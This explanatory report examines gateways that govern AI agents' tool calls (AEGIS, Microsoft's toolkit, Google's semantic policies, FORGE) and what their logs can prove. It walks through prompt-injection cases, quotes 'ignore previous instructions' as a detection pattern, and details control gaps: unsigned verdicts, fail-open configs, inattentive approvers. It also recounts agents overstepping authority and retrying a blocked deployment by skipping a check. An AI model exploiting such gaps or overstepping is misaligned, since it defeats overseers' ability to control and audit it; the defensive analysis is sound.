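# Governed tool access for AI agents: what gateways control and what their records prove

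## What a governed tool call is, and what its record can be asked to prove

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function, such as querying a database or sending an email, and supplies its arguments. The program executes the call and returns the result, and the model then writes another call or its final answer. The model produces only text, so it affects files, accounts and other people's inboxes through the calls the program executes.

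Governed tool access means placing a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway receives each call, applies a policy (the rules on which calls may go ahead) and records both the call and its own decision. Operators keep these records so they can investigate when something goes wrong. If customer data ends up in the wrong inbox, for example, someone has to work out what the agent did, what led it to do so and whether the conduct was unsafe. A log entry that answers one of these questions may help very little with the others.

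### How a call reaches a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic popularised as an open-source framework in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The protocol has a client on the agent's side and servers that offer tools. According to the MCP documentation, the protocol's inner layer defines the structure and meaning of messages using JSON-RPC 2.0, a text format for calling functions on another machine, and its outer layer transports the messages.

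Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification of July 2026, defines the two messages that matter here. The client sends `tools/list` to get a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. The client then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the chosen arguments, and the server returns content and an `isError` flag that indicates whether the tool failed.

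The protocol specifies much less about permission. The specification requires servers to implement "proper access controls" but does not define them. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call and that clients log tool usage. The NSA adds that authorisation in MCP is optional and that many implementations omit authentication. Its guidance predates the July revision, but the call format in that revision still requires no policy check before the server executes a call.

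### Deciding and enforcing

A gateway supplies the missing step. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, described in April 2026, is a gateway that sits between an MCP client and the tool servers and evaluates each call before execution. Its decision to allow the call, deny it or hold it for human approval is called the verdict. Writing the rules into the model's instructions instead is a weak security boundary, because the model may not follow them. In Microsoft's internal test, which included 45 adversarial prompts, that approach produced a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The exact figure deserves little weight because Microsoft was presenting its own remedy.

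In a gateway, a policy decision point compares each call with the policy and returns a verdict, and a policy enforcement point forwards or blocks the call. The two may be a single program, or they may run on different machines under different teams. The separation matters for records because the decision point's log can contain "deny" for a call that a misconfigured enforcement point let through. The enforcement point can also act on a verdict that is out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a customer-support agent goes on relying on cached permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

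The standard for judging such a component comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. A reference monitor must meet three requirements.

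- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, so that no program can go around it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The last requirement supports the other two, because without it no one can know that the mechanism works correctly in all cases. Anderson wrote that if testers try to get past the controls and fail, the security of the system is still unknown.

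Anderson's example of a failure applies fairly well to agents. The hardware under the GCOS III operating system confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called a supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended, and a supervisor acting for a user is in effect an extension of that user. The panel could not fix this by counting the supervisor as part of the security mechanism, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A gateway that allows calls to a tool for running shell commands has a similar weakness. It checks the call, but the command then runs with whatever access the tool has.

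*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published three years after Anderson's work, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko's course slides for *CSE 127* (2017) reproduce the page that contains them. Two of the principles matter for everything that follows. One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, this means that every action passes through the gateway and no other route to the tools exists. An agent that has a command line and can read a file containing a mail password can reach the mail account without the gateway, however good the gateway is. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

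Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of a violation. The usual argument for the principle is that it limits the damage from an error. Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a reason that bears directly on records. When fewer programs hold a privilege, an auditor has fewer to examine if someone suspects its misuse.

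### One email and its record

Consider an invented and harmless case. An analyst asks an agent to mail the weekly sales report to the finance team. The policy allows mail to company addresses and holds mail to outside addresses for approval. The agent's client sends this call, shown here without the metadata that MCP requires:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
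            "arguments": {"to": "finance@example.com",
                          "subject": "Weekly sales",
                          "attachment": "sales-w40.pdf"}}}
```

The gateway checks the request's credential, finds that the address belongs to the company, and forwards the call to the mail tool's server. The server replies that it has queued the message. The gateway passes the reply to the agent and completes its record.

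| Field | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Gateway's clock |
| Credential | Token of the account `report-agent` | Request; the gateway verified it |
| Client | `office-assistant`, version 2.1 | Client's own declaration |
| Tool and arguments | `send_email`, with the address, subject and file name above | Agent's call |
| Policy | `mail-rules`, version 12 | Gateway |
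| Verdict | Allow | Gateway |
| Result | "Queued for delivery", `isError` false | Mail tool's server |

The right-hand column matters most to an investigator because the gateway produced or verified some of these values itself and only copied others from what the client or server reported. The record also contains the attached file's name but not its contents, so the entry will look the same if someone later replaces `sales-w40.pdf`. The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of results. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data change, so logging one for the attachment would let an investigator detect the replacement.

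One record covers one call. The ordered records of a whole run form an action trace. A transcript is a fuller log that also holds the prompts, the tool results and any reasoning text the operator kept. Under the previous version of MCP, a server could issue a session ID that every later request had to carry (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so an operator who wants to know which calls belonged to the same run must add an identifier for the run.

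The email also shows why attempted and executed actions need separate names. An attempted action is any call the agent issues, whether or not it takes effect. If the agent had addressed the report to someone outside the company, the gateway would have held the call, and an approver might have refused it. The record would still document an attempted action, even though no message was sent. An allowed call may also never take effect. If the tool does not exist, the server returns a protocol error; if it fails while running, `isError` is true. If the gateway times out before the server answers, its own records cannot show whether the message was sent. A client that then retries may send the report twice because, as the NSA points out, MCP does not itself ensure that repeating an operation leaves the result unchanged.

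### Where the address came from

Suppose the analyst never typed the finance team's address, and the agent instead found it on a web page or in an email it read while preparing the report. The call and its record would be identical, even though the address's provenance (whether it came from the user, a trusted tool or an untrusted source) would be different. The standard fields of a `tools/call` request hold a tool name and arguments, and neither shows where an argument came from. A gateway that uses provenance in its policy has to get it from somewhere else.

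Provenance matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and name web search as another route for the attack. Tool descriptions can also carry injected instructions. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious MCP server, whose tool descriptions steered the client into exposing the user's messages without notice or approval. A log at the WhatsApp server would have contained requests from a legitimate client.

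### Eight claims

Someone who opens the record of a tool call may want to rest any of the following claims on it.

1. The request came from this credential.
2. The gateway gave this verdict under this policy.
3. The tool ran.
4. The effect occurred.
5. Nothing else was done.
6. This input caused the call.
7. The agent intended the result.
8. The conduct was unsafe.

The record is strongest on the credential and the verdict, because the gateway checked the credential and issued the verdict. But a credential identifies an account, not who was using it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that holds an authorisation the unit of accountability in a computer system, and their glossary allows several people to share such an entity. Agents widen the gap between account and user. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker compromises a minor tool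 in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. The claim about the verdict has a smaller weakness, which is that "version 12" means something only if the operator kept version 12. Both claims also depend on nobody having altered the record since. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of traces protected against modification.

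The gateway sees only the request going out and the reply coming back, so its evidence that the tool ran is usually just the server's reply. A faulty or compromised server can return `isError` as false without having done anything, so proving that the tool ran requires evidence from the machine that executed it.

Proving that the effect occurred requires evidence from the place where it would appear. For the sales report, that is the finance team's mailbox or the log of the mail system that delivered to it, because a queued message can still bounce.

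A complete set of gateway records supports the claim that an agent did nothing else only to the extent that mediation was complete, meaning every tool call went through the gateway. The investigator has to show that the agent had no other route to the tools and that the permitted tool did no more than its name suggests.

The order of events does not prove that this input caused the call, even when a transcript shows the agent reading a web page immediately before it wrote the address. The direct test is to run the agent again from the same point with the page removed or changed, several times if its output varies, and see whether the call changes. Even if it does, the page may not have given the agent a good reason for the call. Wang and colleagues stress that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

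Proving that the agent intended the result requires evidence of how the model made its choice, and a tool name with its arguments contains none. If an agent sends a report to the wrong address, the log looks the same whether it mistook the address or meant to leak the report. Some transcripts include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. This is relevant evidence, but it may not reflect what actually drove the action.

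Judging conduct unsafe requires some standard of harm, which the policy can at best approximate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. A gateway applying those permissions would record "allow" for both actions.

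## AEGIS: checking and recording a call before it runs

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) say they built AEGIS, an open-source gateway for AI agents, because most software for running agents passes the model's calls straight to the tools. Monitoring products can log a destructive command, but only after the agent has attempted it.

Their main example starts with a harmless request to summarise customer feedback. A prompt injection in the content that the agent reads then leads the model to write a very different call to its database tool:

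```sql
SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --
```

The first statement reads the whole table of users. The second deletes a table called `audit_log`, and the two hyphens turn anything that follows into a comment.

### From the model's reply to a verdict

A developer installs AEGIS by adding two lines of code to the agent's program. These load a library that modifies the software that connects the program to the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the program, sends the tool's name and arguments to the AEGIS gateway and waits for a verdict. The library works with 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

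Yuan and colleagues trust the library and the gateway but not the model. AEGIS does not defend against calls that bypass the library, so it falls short of complete mediation. For example, a script that the agent starts could query the database without any check.

The gateway first extracts the text from the arguments. Arguments can contain nested lists and objects, and an attacker could hide a command deeper than a simple checker searches. AEGIS collects every piece of text down to 32 levels, up to 10,000 pieces, and marks the call as suspicious if it has to stop early.

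It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories. Seven match SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts extra commands into a database query. Others match attempts to reach files outside the folder a tool should read, dangerous shell commands, paths to password and key files, and personal data such as card numbers. It gives the content of the arguments priority over the tool's name, so an attacker gains little by giving a dangerous tool a harmless name.

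These patterns can miss attacks. The only pattern for data theft requires a payload larger than 5 kilobytes and an external URL. A smaller customer list would not match it, though it might match the pattern for personal data. The prompt-injection patterns look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" in the call's arguments. In the feedback example, the attacker's words are in the text that the agent read, but the gateway receives only the resulting query.

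The last check compares the call with the operator's policies, which AEGIS stores as JSON Schema, a format for specifying what structured data may contain. The paper's sample policy makes a database read-only by rejecting any query that contains `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `CREATE` or `TRUNCATE`. Because the policy only matches text, it would reject a harmless search for orders with the status `DELETED`. The match is also case-sensitive, so the policy would allow `drop table` in lowercase, leaving the risk patterns to catch it.

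If a call violates a policy, the gateway denies it by returning `block`. If the call violates no policy but carries a high or critical risk level, the gateway returns `pending` and holds it for a human. All other calls go ahead. One held call in the paper is a command to delete a running server component. While the call is held, the agent runs no tools and makes no further requests to the model, and the library checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. A reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the matched patterns, then chooses Allow or Block.

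### The record of the database call

For the database command, Yuan and colleagues print the request that the library sent and the gateway's reply, which took 6.2 milliseconds.

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `research-agent-01` | Library |
| Session | `sess_a1b2c3` | Library |
| Tool | `execute_sql` | Model's call |
| Arguments | The query above | Model's call |
| Record identifier | `trc_x7k9m2` | Gateway |
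| Verdict | `block` | Gateway |
| Risk level | `CRITICAL` | Gateway |
| Risk signal | `sql_injection`, "Stacked query: DROP TABLE", severity `CRITICAL` | Gateway |
| Category | `database` | Gateway |

The stored version also has a timestamp, a digital signature, its own hash and a copy of the previous record's hash.

The reply identifies a pattern but no policy, even though only a policy violation would block the call under the decision rule just described. A critical risk level alone would send it to a reviewer. The read-only policy may have produced this verdict, but nothing in the exchange confirms that. The paper's other four examples of blocked calls don't identify a policy either. An investigator who suspects a badly written rule would first have to work out which rule blocked the call.

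Chaining the hashes is supposed to expose later changes to any record. But the code printed in the paper computes each hash from the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, and leaves out the verdict. In that version, someone with access to the database could change `block` to `allow` and the hashes would still match.

The exchange also doesn't include the user's request or the feedback the agent read. An investigator can use the session identifier to gather the other calls from the same session, but needs a transcript for evidence of what prompted the query.

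### How much the test of AEGIS proves

Yuan and colleagues assembled 48 attacks from published security guidance and earlier agent benchmarks. The set contains 11 SQL injections, 11 prompt injections, eight shell injections, seven attempts to leave a folder, six requests for sensitive files, three deeply nested payloads and two attempts at data theft. AEGIS blocked all 48. It found the payloads nested at levels 9 and 20, and treated the one at level 50 as suspicious because it exceeded the extraction limit.

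The researchers also ran 500 harmless calls drawn from what they describe as production-like workflows. AEGIS raised false alarms on six of them, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used `OR` in a condition, as many SQL injections do. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The paper's chart gives slightly different values (8.1 and 20.8), but all of these delays are much shorter than the second or more that a model usually takes to reply.

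AEGIS caught all 48 attacks in the test, but a gateway that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore could not rule out a 6% miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the attacks were a random sample of what AEGIS will face. They were not random, because the researchers who built the gateway also chose the attacks, and they chose documented techniques, which pattern matching handles best. None of the categories covers an attack with ordinary-looking arguments, such as an email that sends a sales report to the wrong person. The paper acknowledges that the patterns may miss new variants.

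The false-alarm figure is somewhat more reliable. Six false alarms in 500 calls is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%, if an operator's calls resemble the sample. An organisation whose agents write many complicated database queries should expect a higher rate.

### Microsoft's declared rules

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also relies on explicit rules, but it gives operators more ways to write them. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026) lists simple rules in the configuration format YAML and two specialised policy languages, Rego and Cedar. The toolkit also covers material that the AEGIS pipeline does not check. According to Microsoft, it scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them and inspects tool responses before they reach the agent.

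Declared rules are predictable, because the same call under the same policy gets the same verdict, however persuasive the text that led the agent to make it. Investigators can therefore confirm a verdict by evaluating the call again, provided the call and the policy version were kept. Rules also take little time to apply. Microsoft puts policy evaluation below 0.1 milliseconds, but according to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, this figure covers only the rule engine, and exchanges between agents on different machines will take 5 to 50 milliseconds. AEGIS's 8.3 milliseconds include a network request to the gateway, so that figure isn't directly comparable to Microsoft's.

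The same document acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect a prompt injection that has corrupted the agent's reasoning. The toolkit also checks each call separately, so if a policy allows an agent to read a customer database and to post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel. Policies that cover a whole run are meant to close this gap.

Missing rules can also make the records misleading. The toolkit denies a call when an error prevents it from evaluating a rule, but it allows every call when no rules are loaded. Microsoft describes how a dashboard could still show the agent as "governed" in that case. An "allow" in such a log would mean only that there was no rule to check the call against. In another of Microsoft's examples, the log reads "action allowed, executed" for a web request that returned stale data.

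### Google's model as judge

Google Cloud's semantic governance policies use a language model where AEGIS and Microsoft's toolkit use a rule engine. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the proposal and passes it to a policy engine. According to Google Cloud, the engine receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of available tools and the operator's plain-English constraints. Its model then checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the constraints. If either check fails, the engine removes the call from the reply and returns a denial with a written reason.

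The argument for this design is that the same call can be right for one request and wrong for another. In Google's example, Jordan asks an agent to read new emails each morning and process what it can. Sasha then sends an email that tells assistants to forward every incoming message to an outside address. The agent has permission to send mail, so a rule that checks only permissions would allow the forwarding. A judge that compares the forwarding with Jordan's request has grounds to refuse. The AEGIS example is similar. Even without the command that deletes another table, the call would be suspect, because a request to summarise feedback gives the agent no obvious reason to read the table of users.

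Plain English also lets compliance staff write rules that programmers would struggle to encode, and change them without a new release of the agent. But the verdicts then depend on how the rules are worded. Google Cloud warns operators against constraints such as "not to create servers that are too expensive" and recommends exact limits and the tool's own parameter names. A conventional rule engine could check an exact limit like "refunds of $80 or less" without a model, though. Google presents the semantic check as an addition to ordinary access controls.

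Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates. The closest measurements come from a similar design in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a model reviews commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

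In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite a code repository's history. Explicit rules would not settle such cases either, unless they banned the action outright.

Google's engine receives the chat history, while Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and all tool outputs from what its reviewer reads. This is meant to prevent the agent, or an attacker using a web page, from persuading the reviewer to approve a call. But the reviewer also loses some information about where the details of a call came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

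The sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* contains the tool's name (`process_refund`), the verdict, the amount of text the model processed and a rationale, which says that the refund matches the user's request and complies with a constraint on the length of order IDs. The rationale reflects Google's semantic approach and explains the verdict better than AEGIS's pattern name does. But the sample has no field for the refund's amount or the user's prompt. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes a separate request log that identifies the type of MCP request and the tool, but it lists no field for the tool's arguments. Someone investigating a disputed refund would need another source for the amount.

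### What a human approval is worth

AEGIS and Microsoft's toolkit can both hold a call until a human decides, and Microsoft's toolkit can also require a set number of people to agree (a quorum). Human review makes most sense when the decision depends on facts outside the system. For example, someone on the operations team may know immediately whether the team wants a particular server component deleted that afternoon, which a gateway cannot determine.

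People who approve calls all day stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read them carefully. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

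Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the model reviewer the default, and the testers were not risking their own code. A security officer who sees only a few held calls a day may do much better. The decline over a session still supports AEGIS's practice of sending only high-risk calls to a reviewer. It also means that an approval in a log shows only that someone with access to the approval screen chose Allow, not that they understood the command.

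An approval can also be just the user's claim. Google Cloud gives the example of a constraint that forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the policy engine finds this statement in the conversation and allows the campaign. In Google's example, nobody asks the vice-president, so the record would show only that the user reported an approval.

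### What a denied call shows

A denial is good evidence that the agent issued a particular call and that the gateway found it matched a rule or conflicted with the user's request. It is weaker evidence that the call did not run, because in AEGIS the library inside the agent's program still has to enforce the verdict. Google's engine has a dry-run mode that logs verdicts but lets every call proceed, so that operators can test their constraints. The sample log entry has no field for this mode, so an investigator who finds `DENY` in the log also needs to know whether the operator had dry-run mode on at the time.

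The cause of the call is harder still to establish. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous:

- It understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Planted instructions have hijacked it.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

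Its reviewer blocks the action in all four cases, which is sensible protection but leaves the investigator with four possible explanations for one log entry. Two accounts in the AEGIS paper illustrate the difficulty. In the introduction, the destructive query comes from text planted in content the agent reads while summarising feedback. In the later demonstration, the user talking to the agent submits the attack. The fields in the table above would be identical in both cases. The target's name, `audit_log`, might even suggest an agent trying to cover its tracks, although in both accounts the destructive aim belongs to a human attacker. To tell such cases apart, investigators need a transcript and, where the agent's own aims are in doubt, tests for intention.

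The rule may also be at fault. Suppose one call in 1,000 is an attack (an invented rate), and a gateway catches every attack but wrongly stops 1.2% of harmless calls, the false-alarm rate in the AEGIS test. Out of 10,000 calls, it would stop 10 attacks and about 120 harmless calls, so only one stopped call in 13 would be an attack. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of stopped calls that are false alarms. The number of stopped calls is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

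A denial also does not show what would have happened if the call had run. The attempt would have been harmless if the table did not exist, the agent's database account lacked the right to delete it, or the database software refused two statements in one query. But the deletion might also have succeeded and destroyed the only log of earlier activity. To find out, an investigator would have to examine the database's permissions and contents as they stood at the time, or repeat the query on a copy.

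An investigator can learn more from what an agent does after a denial than from the denial. Claude Code returns each denial to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. It stops the agent after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session. In one incident Anthropic describes, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The second command is much more informative when read with the first.

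## FORGE: policies that depend on the history of a run

Two calls that a policy allows can together cause a leak, as in Microsoft's example of the customer list posted on Slack. Suppose an agent prepares budget summaries and orders supplies, so the policy lets it read the company's salary file and email outside suppliers. It could then email the salaries to a caterer. No rule about a single call solves this, because banning reads of the file would end the budget summaries and banning outside email would end the orders. The operator wants a rule that depends on the sequence of calls and blocks outside email once salary data has reached the agent.

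The gateway could set a flag when the agent opens the file, which works for one agent but less well for several agents that pass messages to each other. One agent might read the file and send a summary to a second, which then writes the email without opening the file. A flag on the first agent would miss the email, and a flag on the whole system would block agents that never received the salary data. To avoid both errors, the gateway needs to track which earlier events influenced each event.

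Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a gateway that keeps this information. They first circulated it in February 2026 as PCAS and now call it FORGE.

### Events, facts and rules

FORGE stores a run as a graph of events: messages, the tool calls that models write, and the results that tools return. An arrow from one event to a later one means that the later event depends on the earlier one. When a model writes a reply, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input. Such an arrow shows that the model received the message, but not that the message changed the reply.

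Operators write policies about this graph in Datalog, a logic programming language with a long history in access control. A Datalog program consists of facts, such as "event 2 depends on event 1", and rules. The rule `Head :- Body1, Body2` means that the head holds if every condition in the body holds. The evaluator applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions as new facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Plain Datalog rules cannot create new objects, so the process always ends, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. This matters because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

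Here is an invented policy for the salary file, in a simplified form of FORGE's notation:

```
// Trace what an event depends on.
Depends(later, earlier) :- Edge(earlier, later).
Depends(later, earlier) :- Depends(later, middle), Edge(earlier, middle).

// Find events downstream of a confidential file.
Exposed(event) :-
    Depends(event, read),
    ToolResult(read, "read_file", file),
    Confidential(file).

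// Refuse outside mail proposed in such an event.
Deny(action) :-
    Actions(action), is_tool(action, "send_email"),
    External(tool_arg(action, "to")),
    Current(event), Exposed(event).
```

The second rule for `Depends` uses `Depends` in its own definition. This is recursion, and it lets the policy follow a chain of any length. FORGE generates the facts about events, and in this example the operator supplies the lists of confidential files and outside addresses. When the second agent tries to email the caterer, the facts are:

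```
ToolResult(1, "read_file", "hr/salaries.csv").
Edge(1, 2).      // 2: the first agent's summary
Edge(2, 3).      // 3: the second agent's reply
Current(3).      // event 3 proposes the action
Actions(4).      // 4: send_email to orders@caterer.example
Confidential("hr/salaries.csv").
External("orders@caterer.example").
```

The first rule gives `Depends(2, 1)` and `Depends(3, 2)`. The second rule combines `Depends(3, 2)` with `Edge(1, 2)` to give `Depends(3, 1)`, which connects the second agent's reply to a file that this agent never opened. `Exposed(3)` follows, and then `Deny(4)`. Without `Edge(1, 2)`, the rules could not derive `Depends(3, 1)`, and no rule would deny the email.

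The policy doesn't check the text of the email, so it would also block a message that only orders sandwiches from the caterer. A denial is therefore evidence that salary data was upstream of the email, but not that the email contained any.

Operators can also write rules that allow actions. FORGE's base rule authorises an action only if an authenticated caller proposed it, at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

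### From proposal to execution

FORGE wraps the functions through which common agent frameworks run their tools, as well as two widely used Python libraries for web requests. Developers can therefore add it to an existing agent without redesigning the agent. Each action then goes through the same steps:

1. An agent receives a message and proposes an action.
2. The wrapper makes sure that the graph contains the events on which the action depends, and sends the proposal to the monitor.
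3. The monitor's policy engine verifies the caller's identity and waits until its own copy of the graph includes those events. Otherwise it might decide before it had received the news that the agent had just read the salary file.
4. The engine evaluates the rules against the action's backward slice, which is the set of all events from which a chain of arrows leads to the action.
5. If the verdict is allow, the tool runs and FORGE adds the result to the graph. If the verdict is deny, the tool does not run, and the agent receives an explanation and often a suggested remedy.

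A denied action adds no action node to the graph, but the tool call the model wrote remains there as an event. An investigator who wants to count attempts has to count those tool calls.

The explanation that accompanies a denial describes the violated rule, but it can mislead. In one experiment, the message for a blocked email reads "Action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input". But breaking the rule shows only that the agent had both sensitive and untrusted material in its context when it tried to send an external email.

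### The experiments

In the simplest test, Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a set of files at four levels of secrecy. One file contained a planted "system update" with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. Without FORGE, the agent obeyed in all five trials. FORGE blocked every outside email under each of the three policies tested. The agent also completed a harmless task, emailing a report to a cleared colleague, in every trial. The average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. These results show that the mechanism works, but five trials of one attack are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

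A much larger test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while some of the data it reads contains prompt injections. Each configuration ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times, using GPT-4o. FORGE enforced two policies that use the history of the run. The first policy comes from FIDES, a design published in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). This policy refuses any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, and it stops confidential data from going to destinations without clearance. The second policy, written by Palumbo and colleagues, checks the provenance of individual arguments. It can allow an email after the agent has read untrusted text if, for example, the user asked for the email and supplied the address.

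In all four configurations below, the agent also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
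| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Both FORGE policies nearly eliminated the attacks, but under the FIDES policy the agent finished only a third of its harmless work. Checking individual arguments almost doubled that share without any loss of security. The share was still 21 percentage points lower than with no added protection, so an operator who can tolerate a few successful attacks might prefer the list of permitted tools. The attack was a fixed one from the benchmark, so the results don't show how well either policy would stop an attacker who had studied it.

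FORGE did better on customer service. The researchers tested it on τ²-Bench, in which agents handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers. They translated the companies' written rules into Datalog and ran 1,968 trials with FORGE and as many without. FORGE denied 246 calls in 199 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those trials. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, while running time changed by less than 7%. An earlier version of the paper reported a rise from 48% to 93% on customer-service tasks. The newer figures are the better guide, as they cover all 164 tasks in the two domains.

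The benchmark mostly checks the final state of the company's database, so these success rates do not measure compliance directly. Without FORGE, agents in 17 retail trials looked up product information before the customer had logged in, and 13 of those trials still earned full marks.

The last main test used five agents that assess whether a type of drug is linked to a medical outcome. The policy required a supervisor's approval before an agent queried the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. When FORGE was running, it blocked 40 queries until the agents had obtained approval. The agents answered every question correctly in both conditions. But the approval came from a tool, and FORGE's message instructed the agents to call that tool repeatedly until it gave approval. The graph would then show the required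 approval before every query, but not whether a supervisor had considered the request.

Evaluating the rules takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program. Most of the extra time in the drug study came from agents recovering from denials.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

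Some policies are out of reach for FORGE and every similar gateway, however expressive the policy language. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established the limit for a monitor that watches a single run as it happens and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property. This means that every violation shows up after a finite number of events, and that nothing the system does afterwards can undo it. If P is the set of acceptable runs, σ is a run and σ[1..n] is its first n events, the condition is:

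σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that, for every continuation τ, σ[1..n]τ ∉ P

The monitor can base a decision to stop a run only on the events so far. If those events could still be the start of an acceptable run, stopping it may cut off a run that would have complied. If a bad run never reaches a point where its failure is certain, the monitor never has enough grounds to stop it.

The salary policy meets the condition. A run violates it when the outside email leaves, whatever happens next, and the monitor can refuse that email. The policy "every customer who writes in eventually gets a reply" does not meet it. After any number of events the agent might still reply, and stopping the agent would only ensure that it never does. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes a violation visible at a definite time, but a monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it can't write the reply or keep time from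 passing. A policy therefore has to be a safety property to be enforceable, but that isn't always enough.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a paper about another monitor for agents, points out that Schneider's limit also excludes policies that compare several runs. For example, an operator worried about prompt injection might want a rule that text written by strangers must not change what the agent does. Whether a run breaks this rule depends on what the agent would have done if the text had been different, which the run itself does not show.

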